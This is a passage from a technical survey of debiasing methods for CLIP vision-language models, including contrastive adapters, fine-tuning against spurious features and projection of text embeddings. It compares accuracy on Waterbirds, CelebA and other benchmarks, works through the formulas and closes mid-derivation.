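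A comparison in their appendix supports this. They gave each test image the class of its most similar training image, a procedure taken from TIP-Adapter. With the ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 39.9% on Waterbirds and 19.4% on CelebA. Many minority images evidently have a nearest neighbour from the wrong class, although a group with 56 training images also provides few possible neighbours.

The cross-entropy loss does little to change this layout. With two classes, the loss for one image is

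log(1 + exp(−m/τ))

where m is the image's similarity to the correct prompt minus its similarity to the wrong one. At τ = 0.01, a margin of 0.05 already brings the loss down to 0.007, and training then has almost no reason to move the image further. The formula contains no other images. Two images that each have a similarity of 0.3 to the correct prompt can have any similarity to each other between −0.82 and 1.

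Two images of the same class can be far apart without harm if both are on the correct side of the decision boundary. But when a small group remains on the wrong side, its errors barely affect the average loss. Pulling its images towards correctly classified images of the same class gives training another way to move them.

Zhang and Ré also give a theoretical argument, taken from earlier work on contrastive training. The distance between groups of the same class helps bound how much worse the model can do on one group than on the class as a whole. The bound grows with the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. They estimated this constant at 29.3 for a trained adapter, much lower than published estimates for large networks.

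### Training a contrastive adapter

Training needs class labels but no group labels:

1. Run every training image through CLIP once, store the embeddings, and record a predicted class for each image. For Waterbirds and CelebA, these predictions come from the same clustering procedure that Zhang and Ré used for DFR, and for other datasets from the class prompts.
2. Take each image with a wrong prediction as an anchor.
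3. For each anchor, draw P positives at random from the images of the same class with correct predictions. These are likely to belong to a different group from the anchor.
4. Find the anchor's nearest neighbours among the images of other classes, and draw M hard negatives from them.
5. Update the adapter with the contrastive loss below, which raises the anchor's similarity to the positives relative to its similarity to the negatives.
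6. Update it again with ordinary cross-entropy on a second batch. Within each class, repeat the images with wrong predictions until they are as numerous as the others.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6, and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

The contrastive loss for an anchor u is

ℓ(u) = −(1/P) Σ_p log [ exp(z(u)·z(p)/τ_c) / ( exp(z(u)·z(p)/τ_c) + Σ_m exp(z(u)·z(m)/τ_c) ) ]

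The outer sum runs over the P positives p and the inner sum over the M negatives m. As before, z is a unit-length adapted embedding, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. The contrastive temperature τ_c is 0.1. Each fraction is the probability of picking the positive from a set containing it and all the negatives.

Suppose the anchor is a waterbird in a forest, the single positive is a waterbird on a lake, and the two negatives are landbirds in forests. The anchor has a similarity of 0.5 with the positive and 0.7 and 0.6 with the negatives. Dividing these by 0.1 and taking exponentials gives about 148, 1,097 and 403. The positive's share of the total is 148/1,648, or 9%, and the loss is −log 0.09 = 2.41. If training changes the similarities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the share rises to 94% and the loss falls to 0.07.

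In the first state, the landbird with similarity 0.7 accounts for 67% of the total and the one with 0.6 accounts for 24%. The gradient is proportional to these shares, so the closest wrong-class image has the largest effect. The cross-entropy loss might already be near zero. For example, if the anchor's similarity is 0.30 to the waterbird prompt and 0.25 to the landbird prompt, its cross-entropy is only 0.007, while its contrastive loss is still 2.41.

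For both Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhang and Ré used 2,048 positives and 2,048 negatives per anchor, and drew the negatives from the 4,096 nearest images of the other class. Waterbirds has only 1,113 training images of waterbirds and 3,682 of landbirds, so the pool includes every image of the other class, and the "hard" negatives are a random sample of that class. On CelebA, the pool covers about 17% of the blond class or 3% of the non-blond class, so the negatives are selected for being near the anchor.

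### Which part does the work

Zhang and Ré removed each loss in turn and measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with repeated errors only | 56.3 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 70.2 | 75.1 |
| Contrastive loss only | 60.7 | 37.8 | 23.1 | 77.7 | 82.4 |
| Both | 83.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 86.9 |

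Repeating the misclassified images doesn't explain the gain. With the ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14, it gave slightly lower scores than the ERM adapter, which doesn't repeat them. The contrastive loss alone was unstable, with a standard deviation of 12.0 points across three runs for the ResNet-101. That loss doesn't use the prompts, so it can gather each class into a tight cluster without placing the cluster near the class's prompt.

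The number of comparisons mattered less. Larger batches tended to help, but training with just one positive and one negative per anchor still did substantially better than zero-shot classification on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

Contrastive adapters improve on simpler methods much more on Waterbirds than on CelebA. With the ResNet-50, the contrastive adapter beats the better version of guessed-group DFR by almost 20 points on Waterbirds but by only 0.4 points on CelebA. When Dehdashtian and colleagues reran both methods on CelebA, upsampled DFR scored slightly higher with the ResNet-50 (89.9% to 88.4%), and the two tied at 83.9% with ViT-L/14.

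Errors in the inferred groups may harm the adapter less than they harm DFR. An anchor that actually belongs to a large group still moves towards its own class, which is usually harmless.

### Nine benchmarks

Zhang and Ré report that contrastive adapters raised worst-group accuracy over zero-shot classification on all nine of their benchmarks, by 8.5 to 56.0 points. The next table gives worst-group and average accuracy for the seven benchmarks other than Waterbirds and CelebA. The first five rows use CLIP's ResNet-50. The last two are text datasets, embedded with the language model GPT-Neo.

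| Benchmark | Zero-shot | ERM adapter | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 (animals) | 6.0 / 86.7 | 70.7 / 94.0 | 62.0 / 90.9 |
| Nonliving-26 (objects) | 6.0 / 72.3 | 61.3 / 92.1 | 55.3 / 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10.001 (small photographs) | 31.4 / 69.8 | 68.2 / 87.3 | 59.7 / 82.0 |
| CIFAR-10.02 (small photographs) | 39.1 / 69.9 | 68.8 / 86.0 | 60.7 / 80.9 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | 10.5 / 13.2 | 41.3 / 43.6 | 39.2 / 41.9 |
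| Amazon-WILDS (product reviews) | 79.4 / 86.7 | 87.2 / 93.6 | 87.9 / 92.6 |
| CivilComments-WILDS (toxic comments) | 16.0 / 74.8 | 32.1 / 37.7 | 50.1 / 54.2 |

The largest gain, 56.0 points, is on Living-17, in large part because the zero-shot score there is only 6.0%. The paper's introduction lists that 6.0% as a CelebA score, but its tables list it under Living-17. Zhu and colleagues report a zero-shot score of 38.0% for the same encoder and dataset, which would reduce the gain to 24 points.

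Despite the 34-point gain on CivilComments, the adapter is barely better than random guessing. It reaches 50.1% accuracy on the worst group and 54.2% on average, while random guessing would get about 50% on every group because the task has two classes. The adapter's average accuracy is also 20 points below the zero-shot classifier's.

The plain ERM adapter has the higher worst-group accuracy in all five image rows. Zhang and Ré say that ERM adapters work better when the groups are balanced, which fits Living-17 but not the two CIFAR datasets, whose groups are very unequal. As with linear probes, whether the group helps to predict the class seems to matter more than balance. When the group doesn't help, focusing on CLIP's mistakes seems to lose some accuracy for no benefit.

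Contrastive adapters do not always improve on zero-shot classification. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the training cats are mostly indoors and the dogs more often outdoors. With the ResNet-50, the contrastive adapter scored 77.9% on the worst group and the zero-shot classifier scored 86.2%. With ViT-L/14, the scores were 91.3% and 93.2%. The method may fail there because CLIP makes few mistakes on this dataset, which leaves few anchors.

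The contrastive adapter can also lower average accuracy. On Waterbirds with the ResNet-50, it gets 89.4%, compared with 92.2% for the zero-shot classifier and 96.0% for the ERM adapter. But with ViT-L/14, it raises average accuracy from 87.3% to 96.2%.

### Parameters, data and time

The adapter has 263,424 trainable parameters for the ResNet-50 and 197,632 for ViT-L/14. Zhang and Ré report these as 1.03% and 0.77% of the parameters of a standard ResNet-50, because the competing methods retrain all of that model's parameters. The ViT-L/14 adapter has less than 0.1% as many parameters as ViT-L/14's own image encoder, which has about 300 million.

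The strongest of those competing methods was Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which uses a small set of group labels to predict the rest and then trains with Group DRO. SSA's published worst-group accuracy was 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. The contrastive adapter's best scores were 86.9% and 90.0%, with different encoders.

Zhang and Ré also trained both methods on subsets of Waterbirds that kept the original group proportions. With 100 images, the smallest group had only one image. The adapter's worst-group accuracy was still 20.8 points above that of zero-shot classification, while SSA's was 17.6 points below it. The paper reports a difference of 42.6 points between the two methods, although these figures imply 38.4. With 250 images, the adapter led by 25.9 points.

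Contrastive adapters have few parameters but are slow to train, because each anchor involves thousands of comparisons. Dehdashtian and colleagues timed the methods with ViT-L/14 on one machine. On Waterbirds, the contrastive adapter took 1,202 seconds, compared with 161 for the ERM adapter and 128 for subsampled DFR. On CelebA, it took 20,602 seconds (nearly six hours), while upsampled DFR reached a similar worst-group accuracy in about 44 minutes.

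### What the frozen embeddings contain

A classifier trained on frozen embeddings has no access to the images. If it recognises waterbirds in forests, the embeddings must already distinguish them from landbirds, and the zero-shot classifier must fail because of the directions its prompts define. Zhang and Ré tested this on Waterbirds with seven image encoders, including two versions of CLOOB, a model similar to CLIP with a different training objective. Contrastive adapters raised worst-group accuracy from 24.1–47.0% zero-shot to 80.7–86.9%. The encoder with the lowest zero-shot score, a large CLOOB ResNet, reached 85.8%, so a poor zero-shot score is weak evidence that an embedding lacks the information needed to classify the birds.

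Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that the information is also easy to extract. Their linear method, PPA, trains only 4,096 weights with the ResNet-50. They then applied the same training procedure to larger models:

| What PPA trains | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 84.3 | 91.1 |
| Two-layer network | 83.4 | 90.4 |
| Whole encoder | 83.7 | 91.8 |

With the ResNet-50, the contrastive adapter's worst-group accuracies of 83.7% and 90.0% are slightly below the linear layer's, so its non-linear transformation appears unnecessary on these two datasets. Retraining the encoder, which could add missing information, brought almost no improvement.

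The embeddings also contain much information about the background. Dehdashtian and colleagues measured the statistical dependence between Waterbirds embeddings and their labels with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero when two variables are independent and detects non-linear as well as linear dependence. The dependence was 0.38 for background and 0.14 for bird type with the ResNet-50, and 0.24 and 0.18 with ViT-L/14.

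Waterbirds and CelebA show subjects that are common in web photographs, and the conclusion may not hold for other kinds of images. Zhang and Ré warn that embeddings may lack the necessary information when the task's images differ greatly from those in pre-training. Their satellite images may be an example. No method they tried with the ResNet-50 exceeded 44% average accuracy over the 62 types of building and land use, though this could also be because the task is difficult.

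### Replications and later methods

Other groups have reproduced the main results. Dehdashtian and colleagues reran the contrastive adapter and got 82.5% on Waterbirds with the ResNet-50 and 85.3% with ViT-L/14, each within two points of the original. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) kept the original settings and changed only the encoder, using three models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from zero-shot scores of 44.5% to 50.3% to 83.2% with ViT-B/16, 83.7% with ViT-L/14 and 87.5% with the larger ViT-H/14. Their own method, which also edits the encoder's attention heads, scored higher with all three.

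The contrastive adapter still needs group labels for its validation images. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) reports similar accuracy without group labels for training or validation. Its method reached 81.2% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA with the ResNet-50, and 86.5% and 88.4% with ViT-L/14. Other methods also learn from mistakes but find them differently. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024) first fine-tunes the layer that maps CLIP's image features into the shared space, then uses the images this tuned model misclassifies to correct the features. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, this method is slightly more accurate than the contrastive adapter with ViT-L/14 (88.2% to 86.9% on Waterbirds and 84.8% to 84.6% on CelebA), but well behind with the ResNet-50.

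All these methods need training images that break the spurious correlation. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests its method on a harder version of Waterbirds, in which every training bird matches its background, and reports that the method is nearly as robust there as on the usual version, in which 95% match. A contrastive adapter trained on the harder version would have no waterbirds on land to use as anchors.

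## Fine-tuning CLIP's encoders against a known or discovered shortcut

Linear probes and adapters use CLIP's embeddings as fixed inputs, so they must give the same answer for two images with the same embedding. Fine-tuning changes the network that produces the embeddings and can therefore separate such images using details that the original embedding left out.

Fine-tuning the encoder can also teach it a new shortcut, because fine-tuning datasets are often small and biased. All zero-shot classifiers built on the same CLIP model share the encoder, so training it on birds also changes the embeddings of other images and may reduce accuracy on unrelated tasks. An adapter avoids this problem because other tasks can use the encoder without it.

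### How much of the encoder changes

Several methods described as fine-tuning CLIP train only its projection layers, the last step in each encoder, which maps features into the space that images and text share. In ViT-L/14, the image projection is a matrix P that turns 1,024 features v into an embedding of 768 numbers. Retraining P can recover features that the original projection discarded. But with two class prompts z₁ and z₂, the model picks the first class when

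(Pv) · (z₁ − z₂) > 0, or equivalently v · Pᵀ(z₁ − z₂) > 0

This is a linear classifier on v, so a linear probe on the same 1,024 features could make any decision that the retrained projection makes. According to the settings in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, the ResNet-50's projection layer receives a 7 × 7 grid of vectors with 2,048 numbers each, so retraining it can also change how much each part of the image contributes.

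### Putting a shortcut into words

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, used language both to find shortcuts and to correct them. Their search has four steps:

1. Run OWL-ViT, a detector that finds objects from their names, on the fine-tuning images. The names come from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, minus those that are classes in the task.
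2. For each class and object, subtract CLIP's accuracy on images without the object from its accuracy on images with it.
3. Rank the objects by this difference.
4. Have a person judge whether each high-ranking object is spurious. Accuracy may also drop when a legitimate clue is missing, such as the yellow color of many taxis.

On ImageNet, the search found these shortcuts in CLIP's ResNet-50:

| Class | Spurious object | Class that CLIP confuses it with | Accuracy difference |
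|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | Baby | Water bottle | 62.1 points |
| Can opener | Can | Letter opener | 45.2 points |
| Eraser | Hand | Pencil case | 18.5 points |
| Whistle | Ring | Padlock | 15.2 points |
| Pencil sharpener | Pencil | Pencil case | 8.4 points |

The paper's text gives the pacifier difference as about 69 points instead. The search can only find things the detector recognises, so it may miss problems such as poor lighting.

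### What the losses pull together and push apart

Yang and colleagues froze both encoders and trained only the projection layers, which had given better accuracy in preliminary tests. They started from CLIP's own loss, pairing each image with prompts for its class, and added contrastive terms similar to the contrastive adapter's loss. The four possible terms differ in what they compare:

| Loss | Pulls together | Pushes apart |
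|---|---|---|
| Class, images | Images of the same class | Images of different classes |
| Class, text | Prompts for the same class | Prompts for different classes |
| Spurious, images | Images of the same group | Images of different groups |
| Spurious, text | Descriptions of the same group | Descriptions of different groups |

The main experiments use both class losses and one spurious loss. The image version needs a background label for every training image, while the text version needs only words that describe the shortcut. The text version works only if CLIP already associates those words with the right visual features.

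The spurious image loss pushes waterbirds on land away from waterbirds on water, whereas a contrastive adapter pulls such groups together. The class image loss also pulls them together, so the two losses partly conflict. The paper's formula for the spurious image loss defines positives by background alone, but its worked example also requires the same class. Removing the class image loss lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 77.5% to 72.0% in the image version and to 75.1% in the text version.

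### Accuracy and attention maps

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the right part of the image. Grad-CAM produces a map of the areas that most affect a class's score. Their measure, adjusted intersection-over-union (AIoU), compares these maps with a box around the bird:

AIoU = overlap of the correct class's map / (overlap of the correct class's map + largest overlap of any other class's map)

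The table gives worst-group and then average results on Waterbirds. The worst group is landbirds on water for ResNet-50 and waterbirds on land for the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 AIoU | ViT-L/14 accuracy | ViT-L/14 AIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 44.9 / 90.8 | 0.479 / 0.507 | 34.0 / 88.5 | 0.551 / 0.579 |
| ERM | 54.4 / 93.5 | 0.139 / 0.514 | 58.1 / 96.8 | 0.680 / 0.636 |
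| CLIP's loss alone | 77.1 / 81.3 | 0.128 / 0.510 | 89.7 / 97.2 | 0.697 / 0.687 |
| Group DRO | 73.7 / 83.3 | 0.274 / 0.509 | 90.8 / 94.1 | 0.644 / 0.669 |
| Added losses, text version | 77.5 / 84.7 | 0.499 / 0.628 | 89.7 / 97.1 | 0.711 / 0.698 |
| Added losses, image version | 77.5 / 83.2 | 0.587 / 0.654 | 90.5 / 96.9 | 0.709 / 0.716 |

The paper's abstract reports gains over ERM of 23 points with the ResNet-50 and 32 with ViT-L/14. Almost all of the gain comes from using CLIP's loss instead of ERM. The added losses contribute at most 0.8 points, or about five test images in ViT-L/14's worst group. Average accuracy was unchanged from ERM with ViT-L/14 but fell by about nine points with the ResNet-50, although the abstract reports no change.

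Fine-tuning the ResNet-50 raised accuracy on one group but lowered it on another. Zero-shot CLIP classified 93.4% of landbirds on land correctly. After fine-tuning with CLIP's loss alone, that figure fell to between 77% and 83%, a range inferred from the published worst-group and average accuracies. Zero-shot ViT-L/14 has a different problem. It seems to favor the landbird class in general, since it recognises only 55.6% of waterbirds on water, where the background should help. A classifier on frozen embeddings could correct much of this bias by moving its decision threshold.

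The added losses had a much larger effect on the maps, but AIoU is hard to interpret. For a single image, the AIoU values of two classes add up to one. With CLIP's loss alone, the ResNet-50 scored 0.10 and 0.13 on the two landbird groups and 0.93 and 0.89 on the two waterbird groups. This would happen if the waterbird map covered the bird in almost every image, whatever its species, while the landbird map lay elsewhere. A classifier could produce that pattern without using the background if it looked for waterbird features and labeled every bird that lacked them a landbird. AIoU also ignores the total amount of overlap, so overlaps of 0.30 and 0.20 give the same score as 0.03 and 0.02. With all four added losses, the ResNet-50 reached its highest worst-group accuracy, 78.2%, but its AIoU on that group was only 0.281.

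On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on two classes, baby pacifiers and water bottles. Worst-group accuracy for pacifiers rose from 30.8% to 96.2% with both their methods and ERM. With can openers and letter openers, their methods lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 68.0% or 72.0%. They attribute this drop to the variety of can openers, the shortage of images and the metal parts that cans and openers share. They did not report accuracy on ImageNet's other 998 classes, so any damage to CLIP's wider abilities would not show up in their results.

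### Finding the shortcut in image regions

Fine-tuning can also create the shortcut. If most butterflies in the training set sit on flowers, the model may learn to treat flowers as evidence of a butterfly. Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, in *RAVL*, developed a method for finding and correcting such shortcuts without a person choosing among candidates. RaVL needs a validation set with class labels, but no group labels:

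1. Divide each validation image into regions and embed each region with the fine-tuned model.
2. Cluster the embeddings so that similar regions, such as flowers, end up together.
3. For each cluster, take the misclassified images from classes on which the model does worse when that cluster is present. Compute how often the region most similar to the wrong answer belongs to the cluster. Discard the cluster if this share is below 25% for every class.
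4. Score each remaining cluster with the formula below, add up the absolute scores over all classes, and rank the clusters.

score = 2 min(n_in, n_out) / (n_in + n_out) × (p_in − p_out)

For one class, n_in and n_out are the numbers of images with and without the feature, and p_in and p_out are the model's accuracies on them. If the model recognises 90% of 40 butterfly images with flowers and 40% of 10 without, the accuracy gap is 0.5 and the weight is 0.4, so the score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The weight keeps a few unusual images from dominating the ranking.

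RaVL then fine-tunes the image encoder and leaves the text encoder frozen. It uses the top-ranked cluster to mark spurious regions in the training images and takes class labels from the captions. An added loss raises the similarity between a class name and the best-matching region outside the cluster, and lowers the similarity between spurious regions and class names. RaVL gives CLIP's ordinary loss a weight of 0.8 and the added loss a weight of 0.2.

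Automating the search removes the human check on whether a feature is spurious. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, RaVL flagged shop signs as a shortcut for fast-food restaurants because accuracy was 79.4% with such signs and 31.2% without, but a person might consider a restaurant's sign a valid clue. RaVL also cannot isolate features that have no specific location, such as gender or brightness, so it does not suit the CelebA task.

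### What the 654 models test

Varma and colleagues planted shortcuts in 620 fine-tuning datasets so that they would know each shortcut in advance. Some datasets paired a digit or item of clothing with a red rectangle, and others paired objects, such as people and couches, in everyday photographs from COCO. They fine-tuned CLIP's ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with three random seeds and kept the cases where, with every seed, the shortcut changed accuracy by more than 10 points both for the linked class and for other classes. This left 654 models, probably 218 cases with three seeds each, since the subtotals for each encoder and type of data are all multiples of three.

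RaVL was tested on all 654 models to see whether it could find the shortcut. On average, 61.8% of its ten top-ranked regions contained the planted feature. The paper reports this as a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, a random ordering that scored 21.2%. Yang and colleagues' search scored 20.0% overall. On the strongest shortcuts, it scored 42.0% and RaVL scored 91.1%. Every method received the correct region boxes.

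The reported 8.2% gain in worst-group accuracy comes only from the COCO models for which RaVL had already found the shortcut accurately, a much smaller set. The table gives mean worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuning method | 192 models, search precision above 60% | 106 models, search precision above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.4 | 31.0 |
| Upsampled | 37.8 | 37.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | 33.6 | 30.7 |
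| RaVL | 39.1 | 40.8 |

The 8.2% is the relative increase from 37.7% to 40.8%, a gain of 3.1 points. Over the 192 models, the gain is 1.3 points. The gain also depends on the encoder. Among the 106 models, RaVL's lead over upsampling is 4.7 points with the ResNet-101 and 0.6 with the ResNet-50. The upsampled baseline repeats images from minority groups that RaVL's search identified, so the comparison measures only the benefit of the new loss. Search and loss together gain 9.8 points over standard fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues' method did no better than standard fine-tuning on the 106 models, though it was tested without its text losses because the text encoder was frozen.

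### Correcting features without naming the shortcut

*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* proposes contrastive feature recalibration (CFR), which needs class labels but no description of the shortcut. CFR first trains CLIP's image projection in the ordinary way and collects the training images that CLIP still misclassifies. Further training pulls each of these images towards 16 correctly classified images of its class and a running average of such images, and pushes it away from 16 images of other classes. A second loss applies the same idea to the whole training set.

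With the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, CFR reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy, or 69.7% without the second loss. Random negatives worked as well as nearby ones. Average accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 90.8% for zero-shot CLIP in the same paper. With ViT-L/14, average accuracy was 96.8%. CFR uses no group labels in training, but the final model was chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

### Penalising the background direction

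Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, used group labels to change the embedding space directly. Their method, SCER, trains an entire network, but they tested it on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and the language model BERT, not on CLIP. It computes the mean embedding of each group. Let Δ_spur be the average difference between backgrounds within a class, and Δ_core the average difference between classes on the same background. For a classifier weight vector β and embedding covariance Σ, define

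r(Δ) = βᵀΔ / √(βᵀΣβ)

SCER adds λ_spur r(Δ_spur) − λ_core r(Δ_core) to the Group DRO loss, with r averaged over the classes' weight vectors. This penalises weights that follow the background and rewards weights that follow the class. If embeddings in each group have a normal distribution with the same covariance, and the training shortcut is extreme, the worst-group error is typically

Φ( ½ r(Δ_spur) − ½ r(Δ_core) )

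where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r(Δ_core) = 3, lowering r(Δ_spur) from 1 to 0 would cut the error from 15.9% to 6.7%. The proof uses signed differences between group means, but the training loss uses their absolute values, so the theorem supports the loss only loosely.

### Fine-tuning compared with a retrained head

The methods differ in what they train and in the group labels they need.

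| Method | Trained part | Group labels in training | Group labels for choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, text version | Projection layers | None, but words for the shortcut | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, image version | Projection layers | Every image | Yes |
| RaVL | Image encoder | Guessed from regions | None |
| CFR | Image projection | None | Yes |
| PPA | Linear layer | Guessed from mistakes | Usually |
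| SCER | Whole network | Every image | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues kept PPA's guessed groups and loss while changing the trained part. With the ResNet-50, they compared a linear layer with an adapter and with prompt tuning, which learns 16 word vectors to place before the class name. All three leave CLIP's encoders frozen:

| Trained part | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, PPA | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, PPA |
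|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 7.9 | 84.3 | 11.9 | 91.1 |
| Prompt | 61.7 | 83.0 | 35.0 | 90.0 |
| Adapter | 61.4 | 78.2 | 60.6 | 91.5 |

The training method matters far more here than which part of the model it trains. PPA also beat ERM on BAR, a dataset of action photographs that has new locations in its test set and no validation data for choosing a model. With the ResNet-50, PPA scored 76.8% and an ordinary probe scored 54.9%, though zero-shot CLIP already scored 74.4%.

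Fine-tuning has no clear advantage in comparisons across papers. On Waterbirds with the ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues reached 77.5% by fine-tuning, while Zhu and colleagues reached 86.8% with a linear layer and true group labels. With ViT-L/14, Yang and colleagues reached 90.5%, compared with 87.2% for PPA and 86.9% for the contrastive adapter, but they used the higher-resolution encoder and labels for every training image.

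With the ResNet-50, CFR beats the contrastive adapter only if the adapter's score is taken from the rerun in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, which got 69.9%. Zhang and Ré's original result and Dehdashtian and colleagues' replication are both much higher. The adapter's weak MetaShift scores in Zhu and colleagues' table match those from the same rerun.

The DFR scores in that table also mostly match those in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, where DFR with true groups beats CFR in six of eight combinations of dataset and encoder. That paper describes training only the projection layer for every method, including the baselines, so it does not compare fine-tuning with an ordinary retrained head. This may also be why its DFR score on Waterbirds with the ResNet-50 is so far below the linear layer's 86.8%.

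Park and colleagues found a case where training the whole network helped. On colored handwritten digits, SCER reached 73.6% worst-group accuracy and DFR reached 67.3%. A quarter of that dataset's labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier could score at most about 75%. On Waterbirds the two methods were almost equal, at 91.2% and 91.0%. SCER had group labels for all training images, while DFR used them only for held-out data.

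Varma and colleagues did not compare RaVL with a linear probe or an adapter, so frozen embeddings might give the same gains. Medical images may be a better case for changing the encoder, because they differ greatly from most web photographs. On chest X-rays with groups defined by illness, race and gender, *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* reports a worst-group accuracy of 0% for zero-shot CLIP with either encoder, and about 68% for the best methods that used group labels. Those methods trained only the projection layer, so the results don't show how much retraining the rest of the encoder would add.

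## Projecting spurious directions out of the text embeddings

Linear probes, adapters and fine-tuning learn from labelled images, but Chuang and colleagues use only text. They describe the spurious feature in a few prompts and remove the directions of those prompts from the class embeddings, which act as the zero-shot classifier's weights. Their plain projection, Orth-Proj, removes the directions completely and sometimes lowers worst-group accuracy. Their calibrated projection, Orth-Cali, also uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the spurious feature, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

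### Class prompts that favor one background

Chuang and colleagues compared class prompts with spurious prompts on both Waterbirds and CelebA. On CelebA, one of the two hair-color prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the male direction and 0.78 with the female direction.

A spurious attribute biases the classifier only when the class prompts differ in their similarity to it. If both hair prompts were closer to the male direction than to the female direction by 0.05, changing an image from female to male would shift both scores equally. On Waterbirds, the waterbird prompt is closer to water and the landbird prompt is closer to land, so the two effects add. The difference between the class embeddings has a dot product of 0.14 with the difference between the water and land directions.

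### Plain projection

Let the columns of a matrix A be the embeddings of the spurious prompts. For Waterbirds there are eight: four for land (a land background, a forest, a mountain and a wood) and four for water (a water background, an ocean, a beach and a port). To find how much of a class embedding z these prompts can account for, look for the combination Ac that comes closest to z. Setting the derivative of ‖z − Ac‖² to zero gives

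AᵀAc = Aᵀz, so c = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz

Subtracting Ac from z leaves P₀z, where

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

The projected text embedding is orthogonal to every spurious prompt's embedding, so its cosine similarity with each is zero. PPA instead uses the same formula to remove the class prompts from image embeddings.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is positive for waterbirds and the second is positive for water backgrounds. The waterbird prompt has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the landbird prompt has (−0.6, −0.8). A photograph of a landbird on a lake has the embedding (−0.6, 0.8), so its similarity is 0.28 to the waterbird prompt and −0.28 to the landbird prompt, and the classifier labels it a waterbird. If the spurious direction is (0, 1), P₀ sets the second coordinate to zero. The class embeddings become (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0), the similarities become −0.36 and 0.36, and the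 classifier correctly labels the image a landbird.

This works because the direction is exact. Suppose the prompts give (−0.28, 0.96) instead, which is 16 degrees off. The waterbird embedding then becomes (0.768, 0.224), so water in an image still raises the waterbird score. If the error is 16 degrees the other way, at (0.28, 0.96), the embedding becomes about (0.34, −0.10), and water lowers the score.

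### Why a few prompts give a poor estimate

The embedding of "This is a picture of an ocean." encodes the background, but also the form of the sentence and whatever CLIP associates with oceans, possibly including seabirds. Projection removes all of this from the class embeddings. Eight prompts also cannot cover every way in which backgrounds differ. The Waterbirds prompts omit lakes, one of the dataset's scene types, and mention mountains, beaches and ports, which the dataset does not have as scene types.

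Chuang and colleagues give similar reasons for adding the calibration step. They cite Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who found that methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings hid much of the bias without removing it.

*Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) projects out a single background vector on Waterbirds and shows how much accuracy depends on where that vector comes from. The table gives worst-group and then average accuracy in per cent for two CLIP encoders.

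| Vector removed | Vision Transformer | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 / 90.4 | 36.1 / 92.9 |
| Text for land or water | 17.5 / 86.3 | 26.6 / 92.1 |
| Text for the type of scene, such as a lake | 46.6 / 89.4 | 44.2 / 93.1 |
| A random picture from Places | 42.7 / 90.6 | 48.3 / 90.7 |
| The picture used as the background | 55.5 / 87.6 | 75.2 / 87.7 |

Both encoders did worse with the general description and better with the specific one, with a difference of 29 points for the Vision Transformer. The actual background picture worked best. Except for the random picture, each vector was matched to the background of the image being classified, which is information a zero-shot classifier doesn't normally have. The random picture helped about as much as the specific text without that information, so some of the benefit may come from removing what scenery photographs have in common.

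### Calibrated projection

The calibrated version adds a set S of prompt pairs. Both prompts in a pair describe the same class but have different values of the spurious feature, such as "A photo of a male celebrity with blond hair." and "A photo of a female celebrity with blond hair." If a matrix P removed gender perfectly, it would map both prompts to the same point. Chuang and colleagues therefore choose the P that minimises

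‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pz_i − Pz_j‖²

where the sum runs over the pairs, |S| is the number of pairs, and z_i and z_j are the embeddings of the two prompts in a pair. The first term keeps P close to the plain projection. The second penalises any difference that remains within a pair, and the weight λ sets the balance between them.

Let C be the average of (z_i − z_j)(z_i − z_j)ᵀ over the pairs. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

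P − P₀ + λPC = 0

and collecting the terms in P gives the closed-form solution

P* = P₀(I + λC)⁻¹

The method therefore needs no iterative training. The factor (I + λC)⁻¹ shrinks a class embedding along the directions in which paired prompts differ. If s is the average squared difference along one of C's principal directions, the factor multiplies the embedding's component in that direction by

1 / (1 + λs)

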